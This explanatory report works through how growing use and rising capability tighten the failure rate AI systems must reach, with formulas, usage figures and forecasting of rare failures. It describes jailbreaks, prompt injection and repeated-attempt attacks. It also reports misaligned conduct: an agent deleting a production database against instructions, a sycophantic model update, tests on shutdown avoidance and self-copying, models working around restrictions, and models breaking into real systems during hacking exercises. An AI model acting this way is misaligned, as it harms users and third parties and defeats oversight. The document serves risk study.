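# How growing use and rising capability lower the failure rate that AI systems must reach

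## What determines how low an AI system's failure rate must be?

The failure rate of an AI system is the share of its uses that end in a specified kind of failure, such as a wrong drug dose, a leaked password or a deleted file. How low that rate must be depends partly on how often the system is used. A rate of one failure in a million uses hardly matters for a tool that a hundred people try out, but it means about a thousand failures a day for a service with a billion daily uses. People query large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

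How low an AI system's failure rate must be depends on how much people use the system, how much harm each failure does, and how much total harm somebody is willing to accept. The acceptable total is a decision rather than a property of the system, and regulators and developers have mostly left it unstated.

### The basic formula

Write N for the volume of use, meaning the number of queries, tasks or agent runs in a period. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a job through a series of actions, such as running code or sending email, and a run is one attempt at one job.) Write p for the failure rate, S for the severity, meaning the average harm that one failure does, and B for the harm limit, the total expected harm per period that someone has decided to tolerate. N uses at a failure rate of p produce N × p failures on average, and each failure does S harm on average, so

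expected harm = N × p × S

Setting expected harm equal to B and solving for p gives the required failure rate, the highest rate that keeps expected harm within the limit:

p = B / (N × S)

Suppose a service handles one million queries a day (N) and its operator will tolerate ten moderate failures a day. If each moderate failure counts as one unit of harm (S = 1), the tolerable harm B is 10 units a day. The allowable failure rate is then p = B / (N × S) = 10 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. Doubling either N or S halves the allowable rate.

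| Case | Queries a day (N) | Harm per failure (S) | Required failure rate (p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1 million | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Use doubles | 2 million | 1 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Severity doubles | 1 million | 2 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Both double | 2 million | 2 | 1 in 400,000 |

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an agent's safety by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity, an approach to risk that they trace to Kaplan and Garrick in 1981. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, multiplies query volume by failure rate to get an expected number of failures. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derive the expected harm from a single decision by multiplying the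 probability of a failure, the probability that the failure causes harm, and the severity of that harm. Their proof assumes that harm comes only from failures and that the degree of automation does not change how often the system fails. They concede that the second assumption may not hold if heavily used automated systems run into more unusual cases, in which case the failure rate would rise with use.

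S averages over all failures, including those that a person catches before they do any damage. If a reviewer catches nine in ten of a system's failures, and these are no milder than the rest, S falls to a tenth of its value and the highest acceptable failure rate rises tenfold. Rabanser and colleagues argue on similar grounds that reliability requirements should scale with autonomy. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working alone.

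Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't show how harm is spread over time. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues calculate that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, give about one harmful output a day. The footnote also equates that average with the chance of seeing at least one, which isn't quite right. If the queries fail independently, the chance of at least one harmful output on a given day is about 63%, and some days bring two or three. The average is the same even if failures are not independent. But a shared fault, such as a flawed update that makes thousands of sessions fail at once, can concentrate the harm in a single day without changing the long-run average.

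An average can also hide the risk of a catastrophe. A million failures costing $1 each have the same expected harm as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would make an agent look safer than it is if it behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. An operator can address this problem by setting a separate harm limit, and therefore a separate required failure rate, for each class of severity.

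### Nines

Rates such as 1 in 400,000 are awkward to compare, so engineers often count reliability in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The mathematician Terence Tao (2021), in *Nines of Safety*, extends the count to every value in between with a logarithm:

nines = −log₁₀(p)

Tao objects to percentages because equal increases can represent very different improvements. Going from 98% to 99% success halves the number of failures and adds 0.3 nines, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.01. How many nines are enough depends on the use. Tao notes that people happily use a weather forecast that is wrong a quarter of the time (0.6 nines), but most would refuse to board an aircraft that crashed on 0.1% of flights (three nines).

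The scale suits this subject because use and severity change by multiples, and logarithms turn multiples into sums. In nines, the formula for the required rate becomes

required nines = log₁₀ N + log₁₀ S − log₁₀ B

For the service above, the requirement is 6 + 0 − 1 = 5 nines. Doubling use or severity adds 0.3 nines, and multiplying either by ten adds one, so a growing service has to become more reliable just to keep its total harm constant. Each added nine means removing 90% of the remaining failures.

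Precautions add up in the same way. By Tao's rule, a filter that stops 90% of a model's failures adds one nine, provided that the filter's misses are independent of the model's weaknesses. If the filter tends to miss the same requests the model fails on, the gain is smaller. Tao gives a similar warning about repetition, using a firm where most workers perform a task flawlessly every time and a few untrained ones always fail. Asking one randomly chosen worker to repeat the task a hundred times is no riskier than asking once, so treating the attempts as independent would greatly overstate the risk.

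### Per query, per task, per run

A failure rate means little unless it specifies a unit, such as a query, a task or an agent run. A query is one request and one reply, while a task may take many queries. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) allows a task to be a sequence of related prompts with a single goal, and it separates the chance of failing one task from the chance of completing a given number of tasks in a row without failure. An agent run can involve a hundred steps or more. If each step fails independently 1% of the time, and one bad step ruins the run, then a run of 100 steps fails about 63% of the time. Holding the run's failure rate to 1% would require a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step.

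Real agents do not follow this conversion exactly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average per-step accuracy in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. A per-step rate measured on short jobs would therefore underestimate how often long ones fail, so operators who care about the failure rate of whole runs have to measure it directly.

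The measured rate depends on the unit, even for one behavior in one product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Either figure can go into the formula, as long as N counts users for the first and messages for the second.

"Per query" can also mean two things. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. When the model gave its single most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer, because many had a small but nonzero chance of producing one each time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the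 chance that a particular query yields a given bad output when the model answers it once the "elicitation probability". The p in the formula is the average elicitation probability over all the queries users send, so it can change when users change, even if the model stays the same.

A measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater ran 90 prompts from a safety benchmark 100 times each through two open models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Counting only harmful replies, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%. Including replies that merely failed to refuse raised Gemma's rate to 19.5% and GPT-OSS's to 1.7%. Including gibberish as well left Gemma's rate unchanged and raised GPT-OSS's to 7.8%. Gemma therefore failed about 4, 11 or 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS, depending on the definition. The prompts all came from safety and security categories,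 and none of these figures estimates a failure rate for everyday traffic.

### Errors, attacks and misaligned actions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts harms by who, if anyone, is the adversary. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, while mistakes have no adversary. The paper also includes structural risks, which arise from the interplay of many people, organizations and systems. No single system is at fault for these, so one system's failure rate cannot capture them. N and p behave differently for mistakes, misuse and misalignment, so the distinction also affects the arithmetic.

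Ordinary errors are failures that nobody tried to cause. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. For these errors, N is all use, and p is an average over whatever people ask.

Attackers cause failures on purpose. They may use a jailbreak, an input designed to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse, or a prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. Prompt injection falls outside Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse because the adversary is usually an outsider and the user is the victim, but the same calculation applies to both attacks. Attackers choose their inputs and try again when they fail, so the relevant N is the number of attempts, which they control. If a defense fails on average once in 1,000 independent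 attempts, the probability that it fails at least once in 3,000 attempts is 95%.

A misaligned action is a harmful or unauthorized step that an agent takes against the intentions of its user or developer, with no attacker involved. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Shah and colleagues reserve the word misalignment for harm that a system causes knowingly, in a broad sense of the word. One can seldom tell from a log whether an agent acted knowingly, so a count of misaligned actions will include some that they might class as mistakes. The opportunities for misaligned actions arise in agent runs, particularly those with access to valuable systems or data they could damage, and averaging over all chatbot queries would bring the rate close to zero.

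The categories overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person. But their remedies and tests differ. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measurements, so a low failure rate in their results is evidence of reliability in ordinary operation, not of resistance to a determined attacker.

### Required rates and measured rates

The failure rate an AI system must reach depends on the limit people choose, while its actual rate in use has to be measured. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certification scheme that separates these two tasks. A public authority first sets a threshold for the acceptable probability of failure, and a statistical test then puts an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system passes only if that bound is no higher than the threshold. Levy and Perl insist that engineering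 alone cannot supply the threshold, and compare it to a speed limit, through which a society accepts some number of road deaths in exchange for mobility. Aviation has an explicit limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. According to Levy and Perl, no major framework for governing AI states such a number, including the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST.

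Developers have not stated a risk tolerance either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as severity times probability, because the framework refers only to "severe harm" without defining it. Without a stated risk tolerance (B), nobody can calculate the failure rate the system must reach (p).

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a numerical failure budget for individual applications. A company adds up its failures per 1,000 requests, weighted by severity, and compares the result with a limit that its legal, compliance, product and technical teams have agreed on. The tolerance for the most sensitive uses is 0.1% undetected failures. At a million requests a day, that would permit 1,000 failures, a hundred times as many as the operator in the earlier example would accept. Because the budget is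 per request, the permitted total doubles whenever use doubles, and whether the total should grow with use is a separate decision.

Measuring the actual failure rate is hard because test sets are small. Jones and colleagues observe that they typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment. If a system has no failures on 1,000 representative queries, that shows at 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, or roughly 2.5 nines. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 queries without a failure. The test queries must also closely resemble real ones, since Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rewording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

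Rare failure rates can be estimated from relatively few samples. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which bad outputs are common, and then correct for the difference. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but an error of a factor of ten is as large as the change in the required failure rate when use grows tenfold.

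## Why does a constant failure rate produce more incidents as use grows?

If an AI system's failure rate stays the same, ten times as much use produces ten times as many failures. To keep expected harm constant while use grows by a factor of g, the failure rate must fall to 1/g of its old value, a gain of log₁₀(g) nines of reliability. The rate must fall further if failures also become more severe.

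A service that grows tenfold must cut its failure rate per use by 90% to keep the number of incidents constant. This is true whether it starts at 90% reliability or 99.9999%, though the cut may be far harder to achieve in one case than in the other.

### How much use has grown

Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) gives OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT as 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the number at 1.2 billion by September 2026. Use grew about 1.5 times in the last year, so the failure rate per user had to fall by a third (0.18 nines) to keep total harm constant. Since 2023 use has grown 12 times, which requires a reduction of about 1.1 nines. A failure that affected one weekly user in 100,000 in 2023 would have to affect no more than one in 1.2 million now to keep the number of people affected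 from rising.

The 1.2 billion may include people who use only OpenAI's other products, so ChatGPT itself may have grown a little less. Either way, the yearly improvement in reliability needed to offset growth has been shrinking, because it depends on the percentage growth in users. ChatGPT added roughly 350 million weekly users a year between 2023 and October 2025, and about 400 million in the year after that. The earlier growth required an improvement of around 0.45 nines a year, and the later growth required 0.18.

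User counts don't measure how much each person uses a system. The technology site TechSpot reports that ChatGPT's daily messages rose from about 451 million in June 2024 to over 2.6 billion in June 2025, a factor of 5.8. At a constant rate of one failure per million messages, failures would have risen from about 450 a day to about 2,600. Holding them at 450 a day would have required cutting the failure rate by a factor of 5.8 in that year, a gain of 0.76 nines of reliability.

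Much of that growth came from new users. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of web-browsing records, found that ChatGPT sessions per household in its sample tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. It attributes 65.5% of the increase to more households using ChatGPT, 14.9% to more sessions per household using it, and the remaining 19.6% to the two combined. Those shares imply that the number of households using ChatGPT grew by a factor of about 2.3, and sessions in each of them by about 1.3. Offsetting the first increase takes 0.36 nines and the second 0.11, so a developer who counted only users would have missed about a quarter of the required improvement.

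Use of software built on OpenAI's models may be growing faster than use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's API, which other companies' programs use to call its models, handled 6 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute in October 2025, according to Willison's notes. Around late February 2026, OpenAI gave a figure of more than 15 billion. CTV News reported that ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users in late February. API traffic had grown to about 2.5 times its October level, while ChatGPT's weekly users had grown by about an eighth. Tokens measure use only roughly, because one long agent run can consume as many as thousands of short questions.

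Figures for agents are less complete. In the same announcement, OpenAI said its coding agent, Codex, had over 2 million weekly users. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), says that by late September Codex and ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks, together had more than 35 million. The later figure covers two products, so the 17-fold difference overstates Codex's growth. But even a fivefold increase would require 0.7 more nines in about half a year, several times what the growth in ChatGPT's users required over a full year.

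| Measure of use | Period | Growth | Required failure rate, compared with the start | Nines to gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT weekly users | 2023 to September 2026 | 12 times | 8% | 1.1 |
| ChatGPT weekly users | October 2025 to September 2026 | 1.5 times | 67% | 0.18 |
| ChatGPT daily messages | June 2024 to June 2025 | 5.8 times | 17% | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT sessions per household | October 2024 to July 2025 | 3 times | 33% | 0.48 |
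| OpenAI API tokens per minute | October 2025 to early 2026 | 2.5 times | 40% | 0.40 |

These figures exclude AI that people use without seeking it out, such as the AI Overview summaries that Google shows above search results.

Growth also changes what people use a system for, which can change the average failure rate. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) finds that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total, and that use grew faster in lower-income countries. If, for illustration, non-work messages failed twice as often as work messages, the shift from 53% to 70% would raise the average failure rate by about 11%, adding to the increase in incidents from higher volume. If they failed less often than work messages, the shift would lower the average.

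### The chance of at least one catastrophe

For frequent, minor failures, the expected number is usually what an operator needs to know. For a failure so serious that even one would be intolerable, it is more useful to know the chance that it happens at all. If each of N uses independently has a probability p of causing it, then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

As long as the number of uses times the failure rate (N × p) is well below 1, the chance of at least one failure is almost equal to N × p, so it grows in proportion to use. In mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT messages at a rate of about 950 billion a year. If one message in 100 trillion led to a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 1%. With ten times the use it would be 9%, and with a hundred times, 61%. Beyond that, the probability levels off as it approaches 100%, and further growth mostly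 adds second and third catastrophes in the same year.

Someone who wants to keep the annual chance below a limit q can turn the formula around:

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/N) ≈ q / N

At 950 billion messages a year, keeping the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 1% requires a failure rate of about 1 in 95 trillion messages, or 14 nines of reliability. No one could confirm that rate by waiting for failures, because 95% confidence would require about 300 years of traffic at that volume without a catastrophe.

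Risk also accumulates from year to year. A constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year gives a chance of just under 10% of at least one over a decade. If the chance is 1% in the first year, but use grows by half every year and the failure rate per message stays the same, the chance over the decade is about 68%.

### Forecasting failures that tests are too small to find

These calculations need a value for p, which small tests often greatly underestimate. Suppose that one query in 100,000 has a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer, while every other query has a chance of one in ten million. The average failure rate is about five in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the few dangerous queries. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including no dangerous queries, in which case the developer would estimate the rate at about one in ten million, fifty times too low. Failures would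 still rise in proportion to use, so a developer who saw none in testing would see them regularly after launch.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, designed their forecasting method for this problem. A query's elicitation probability is informative even if the query has never produced a bad output, and from the highest ones in a test they forecast three kinds of risk in a much larger deployment:

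- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. For jailbreaks, it indicates how well the most effective one would work.
- *Behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. It counts the queries that produce the bad output routinely and ignores those that do so by a fluke.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each of the n queries once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which becomes the formula for a catastrophe above if every query has the same p.

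Jones and colleagues found that the aggregate risk of a failure could be high even when no single query was likely to cause one, because many small chances add up.

The extrapolation, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, has six steps (the logarithms are natural ones):

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query, either by computing how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful output or by drawing many answers and counting the harmful ones.
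2. Turn each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the top score, about two in 1,000 reach the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative, since higher scores are rarer.
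5. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(log n + b) / a.
6. Convert the score back into a probability: p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

A straight line in these units means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same number. If the test shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5. Continuing the line gives forecasts of about 10^(−2.7) (1 in 460) for one query in 10,000, 10^(−1.8) (1 in 60) for one in 100,000, and 1 in 15 for one in a million. A query with a 1 in 15 chance of working would be a practical jailbreak, although no query in the test had more than a small chance.

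The justification for the straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values in big samples tend toward one of three patterns. One is the Gumbel distribution, whose tail gives a straight line in step 4. Jones and colleagues have only an informal argument for expecting this pattern rather than the other two. They compare searching through more queries to training a model for longer, which is known to reduce its prediction error in a similarly regular way.

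The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries or, for aggregate risk, up to 500,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all from 2024. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each sample (the log-normal method).

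In a separate experiment on misaligned actions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The table shows each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
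| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behavior frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The Gumbel-tail method did better throughout, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Across all the sample sizes, 72% of the worst-query forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten, so a minority must have missed by a very wide margin. The Gumbel-tail method tended to err on the side of caution, underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. The tiny error in the fourth row is probably due in part to the format, since a model choosing between two options seldom gives either one a very low probability.

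Most of the misuse tests used the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but only approximates the chance of a useful harmful answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full answers and checked whether they contained the keyword. In cases where no test query worked more than half the time but at least one query in the larger set did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and Angell and colleagues present their less compute-intensive way of estimating small probabilities as a complement to such forecasts.

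The method has two big limitations. First, the deployments in the experiments were at most a few thousand times the size of the test, whereas a day of ChatGPT messages is 2.6 million times the size of a 1,000-query test. Second, the test queries came from the same source as the deployment queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model and that users find new uses for models as they improve, but did not study either.

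Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the worst-query forecast on real prompts labeled "toxic" in the WildChat collection. They measured the probability that a model would open its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts by a factor of almost 100.

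Their explanation is that real traffic contains rare kinds of input that a small test is likely to miss. The test's top scores then describe only the common kinds, and no line drawn through those scores can account for the rare ones. In their example, a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million messages would probably not appear in a test of a million prompts, but would appear about a hundred times in ten billion messages. The queries in the earlier study all came from a model following a single set of instructions, so they were probably more uniform than real traffic. That may be why only about a third of that study's worst-query forecasts were too low.

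Forecasts are less accurate when the test queries differ from those in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which users try to extract a secret password from a model. When they drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also fine-tuned models to make their worst failures easier to predict. This cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on the WildChat prompts, but they have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. For now, a forecast based on a few hundred queries can warn of a coming failure, but it is weaker evidence that none will occur.

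### Repeated attempts

Because attackers can keep trying, the number of successful attacks depends on their persistence as well as on how many of them there are. If A attackers each make k independent attempts, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number who succeed at least once is

A × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

Suppose 1,000 attackers target a model that fails on 1 in 10,000 attempts. If each attacker tries ten times, about one of them will succeed. If each tries 1,000 times, about 95 will succeed, and if each tries 100,000 times, almost all of them will. The number of attackers and the failure rate are the same in all three cases, so a count of weekly users would not show the growth in attempts.

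*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a 2024 paper by Hughes and colleagues, describes a simple attack that repeats a harmful request with small random changes until the model gives a harmful answer. According to a summary by Jones and colleagues, the share of requests that succeed rises predictably with the number of attempts. The models it tested are long out of date, so its success rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the attack requires no special insight into the model, only the patience or money to keep sampling.

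Real attempts are not fully independent, so repeating them generally helps less than the formula implies. Some requests have a fair chance of working, while others have almost none however often someone repeats them. If half of the attackers ask for something the model will never provide, at most half can succeed, even if the average success rate per attempt is the same. Angell and colleagues tried each of their requests 10,000 times and still got no harmful answer to about a quarter of them.

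Two other features of attacks have the opposite effect. Attackers learn from their failures, so their tenth attempt may be much better than their first. They can also publish effective jailbreaks, which let other people succeed on the first try and raise the average failure rate without any change to the model. Worst-query risk is more informative than an average here, because one reliable jailbreak can spread to thousands of people.

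For attacks, the required failure rate is therefore B / (A × k × S), at least while successes are rare. The developer has to guess k.

### Shared faults

The arithmetic so far treats failures as separate events, but one defect can affect a large share of users at once. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company later wrote that its automated tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

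The number of such incidents depends on how many updates a company releases and how well it checks them, and hardly at all on how many messages people send. Suppose a company releases ten updates a year and one in ten has a serious fault. It will average one bad update a year whether it has 100 million users or 1.2 billion. With 1.2 billion users, however, each bad update will reach 12 times as many people, so expected harm grows in proportion to use even though the number of incidents stays the same.

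Shared faults also make a measured failure rate hard to interpret. A defect that spoils 10% of conversations for three days adds only 0.08 percentage points to the failure rate for the whole year. Someone who measures in a normal month will miss it, while someone who measures during those three days will get a figure more than a hundred times the fault's annual average. The formula for the probability of at least one failure also overestimates it, because bunching failures together at the same average rate makes it less likely that any occur in a given period.

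More use can help by exposing faults sooner. If a defect occurs in one session in a million, a service with a million sessions a day will have about one case on the first day, which is easy to overlook. A service with a billion sessions a day will have about a thousand. If the larger service therefore fixes the defect in a tenth of the time, a thousandfold increase in use raises the total harm from that defect only a hundredfold. This depends on users recognizing the failure and complaining about it. Many people did so within days in the case of sycophancy, but users may also enjoy flattery, and a subtler version could have lasted longer.

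### When there are few people or systems to harm

Harm can also level off because a failure has no one new to hurt. Leaking the same password twice is scarcely worse than leaking it once. Suppose that M people or systems are at risk, that each failure hits one of them at random, and that only the first hit does any damage. After F failures, the expected number harmed is about

M × (1 − e^(−F/M))

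If 1,000 systems are at risk, 100 failures harm about 95 of them, 1,000 failures harm 632, and 10,000 harm nearly all. The first tenfold growth in use multiplies the number of systems harmed by 6.6, and the second by only 1.6.

Saturation limits harm less than it might seem to. Harm stays within 5% of the straight line until there are a tenth as many failures as targets, so saturation sets in only after a sizable share of the targets have been harmed. Many harms also repeat. A person who gets bad medical advice in March can get more in June, and a company that restores its files after an agent deletes them can lose them again.

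Saturation also requires a fixed set of targets, and growth in users usually adds new ones. Each new user of a chatbot is someone it can mislead for the first time. In the household data above, most of the growth came from new households, so the number of people exposed was rising almost as fast as use. That cannot continue indefinitely, because ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are already a large fraction of the world's adults. As fewer potential new users remain, growth will have to come from heavier use by the same people and from agents, and one person can start any number of agent runs.

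## Does a more capable model do more harm when it fails?

More capability makes some failures more harmful and leaves others much as they were. An agent that tries to break into a company's network will do far more damage if it is good at hacking, but a chatbot's wrong date for a battle is no more harmful if the chatbot is also good at mathematics. The clearest evidence of rising severity comes from computer security, where the strongest models of late 2026 completed simulated attacks that their predecessors had failed to complete. However, the real break-ins that Anthropic has assessed did modest harm.

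### How severity can rise

For a harmful action to do damage, a model must attempt it and the attempt must succeed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, assesses these two chances separately. If every attempt counts as a failure, the failure rate p is the chance of an attempt, and the severity is

S = (chance that an attempt succeeds) × (harm done by a success)

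If only completed break-ins count as failures, better hacking raises the failure rate rather than the harm per failure, but the expected harm is the same whichever way failures are counted.

A more capable model is more likely to succeed when it attempts something harmful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in April 2026 that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). A break-in attempted by one of those older models would probably not have succeeded. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

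Users also tend to give better models more access. A chatbot without tools can only produce text, which does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent with a company's passwords can do harm itself. Anthropic's staff use Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent, and Anthropic says the model has the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions considered in its risk report, although it can't manage access controls. The company thinks a model is very unlikely to cause serious harm if it can't reliably do complex work and people review its output closely. It thinks the risk is higher when models do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight.

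A mistake can do more harm in a harder task. Mythos Preview can do many jobs that would take a specialist hours or days, though not with full reliability. A mistake in such a long job may affect more code or data than a mistake in a short one, and a reviewer has to search through more work to find it. The agent also takes more steps before anyone checks its work. In four break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run without human intervention.

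Many attempts end harmlessly because an obstacle stops them, such as a missing password or a sign-up form that asks for a phone number. A weak agent stops there. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that Mythos Preview's skill in software engineering and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions. If a precaution stopped nine in ten harmful attempts by an older model but stops only five in ten by a newer one, severity rises fivefold.

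A jailbreak is also more useful to an attacker when the model is more capable. An older model might have given a would-be hacker some general advice, while a newer one can carry out the attack. The added harm depends on how much help the model gives that the attacker couldn't easily have found elsewhere, so an answer that is also in a library book adds little, however capable the model is.

These effects multiply. Suppose a new model is half as likely as the old one to attempt a harmful action, but its attempts succeed twice as often and each success does three times the damage. Its expected harm per run is then three times the old model's, even though it attempts harmful actions less often.

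### Best aligned, but riskiest

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the system card, which reports the model's safety tests, the company called it the best-aligned model it had released, meaning that its behavior came closest to what Anthropic intended. The company added that the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compared the model to a mountaineering guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs, and the guide has the skill to take them to more remote and dangerous parts of the mountain. The added danger can outweigh the guide's extra caution, so these clients may end up in more danger than those of a careless novice who never leaves the easy slopes.

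The analogy shows only that this outcome is possible. The experienced guide is still safer on any given climb, so the total risk depends on how much harder the new climbs are. The analogy also understates the problem, because climbers choose their guide and accept the danger, while an AI agent can harm people and companies that never chose to use it.

The companion risk report puts the overall risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic bases this on four findings. The model seemed to be Anthropic's best aligned so far, though it sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles. It was much more capable than any earlier model, and people used it more autonomously. Monitoring and alignment testing had improved since the release of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security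 processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant danger with a model of this ability, but that more capable models would need more rigor.

The rating covers only harmful actions that a model takes on its own inside an organization, such as undermining safety research or planting weaknesses in code. It leaves out accidental mistakes and deliberate misuse, as well as external use, because Anthropic had released the model only to selected customers. The rating is also given in words rather than numbers. "Higher" could mean 10% higher or ten times as high, so nobody can use it to calculate a required failure rate.

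The jump in ability also weakened the evidence behind the rating. Anthropic normally takes some reassurance from the fact that none of its earlier models showed signs of pursuing dangerous goals of their own. It gave that record less weight this time because the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases.

### Four break-ins during hacking tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against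 hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

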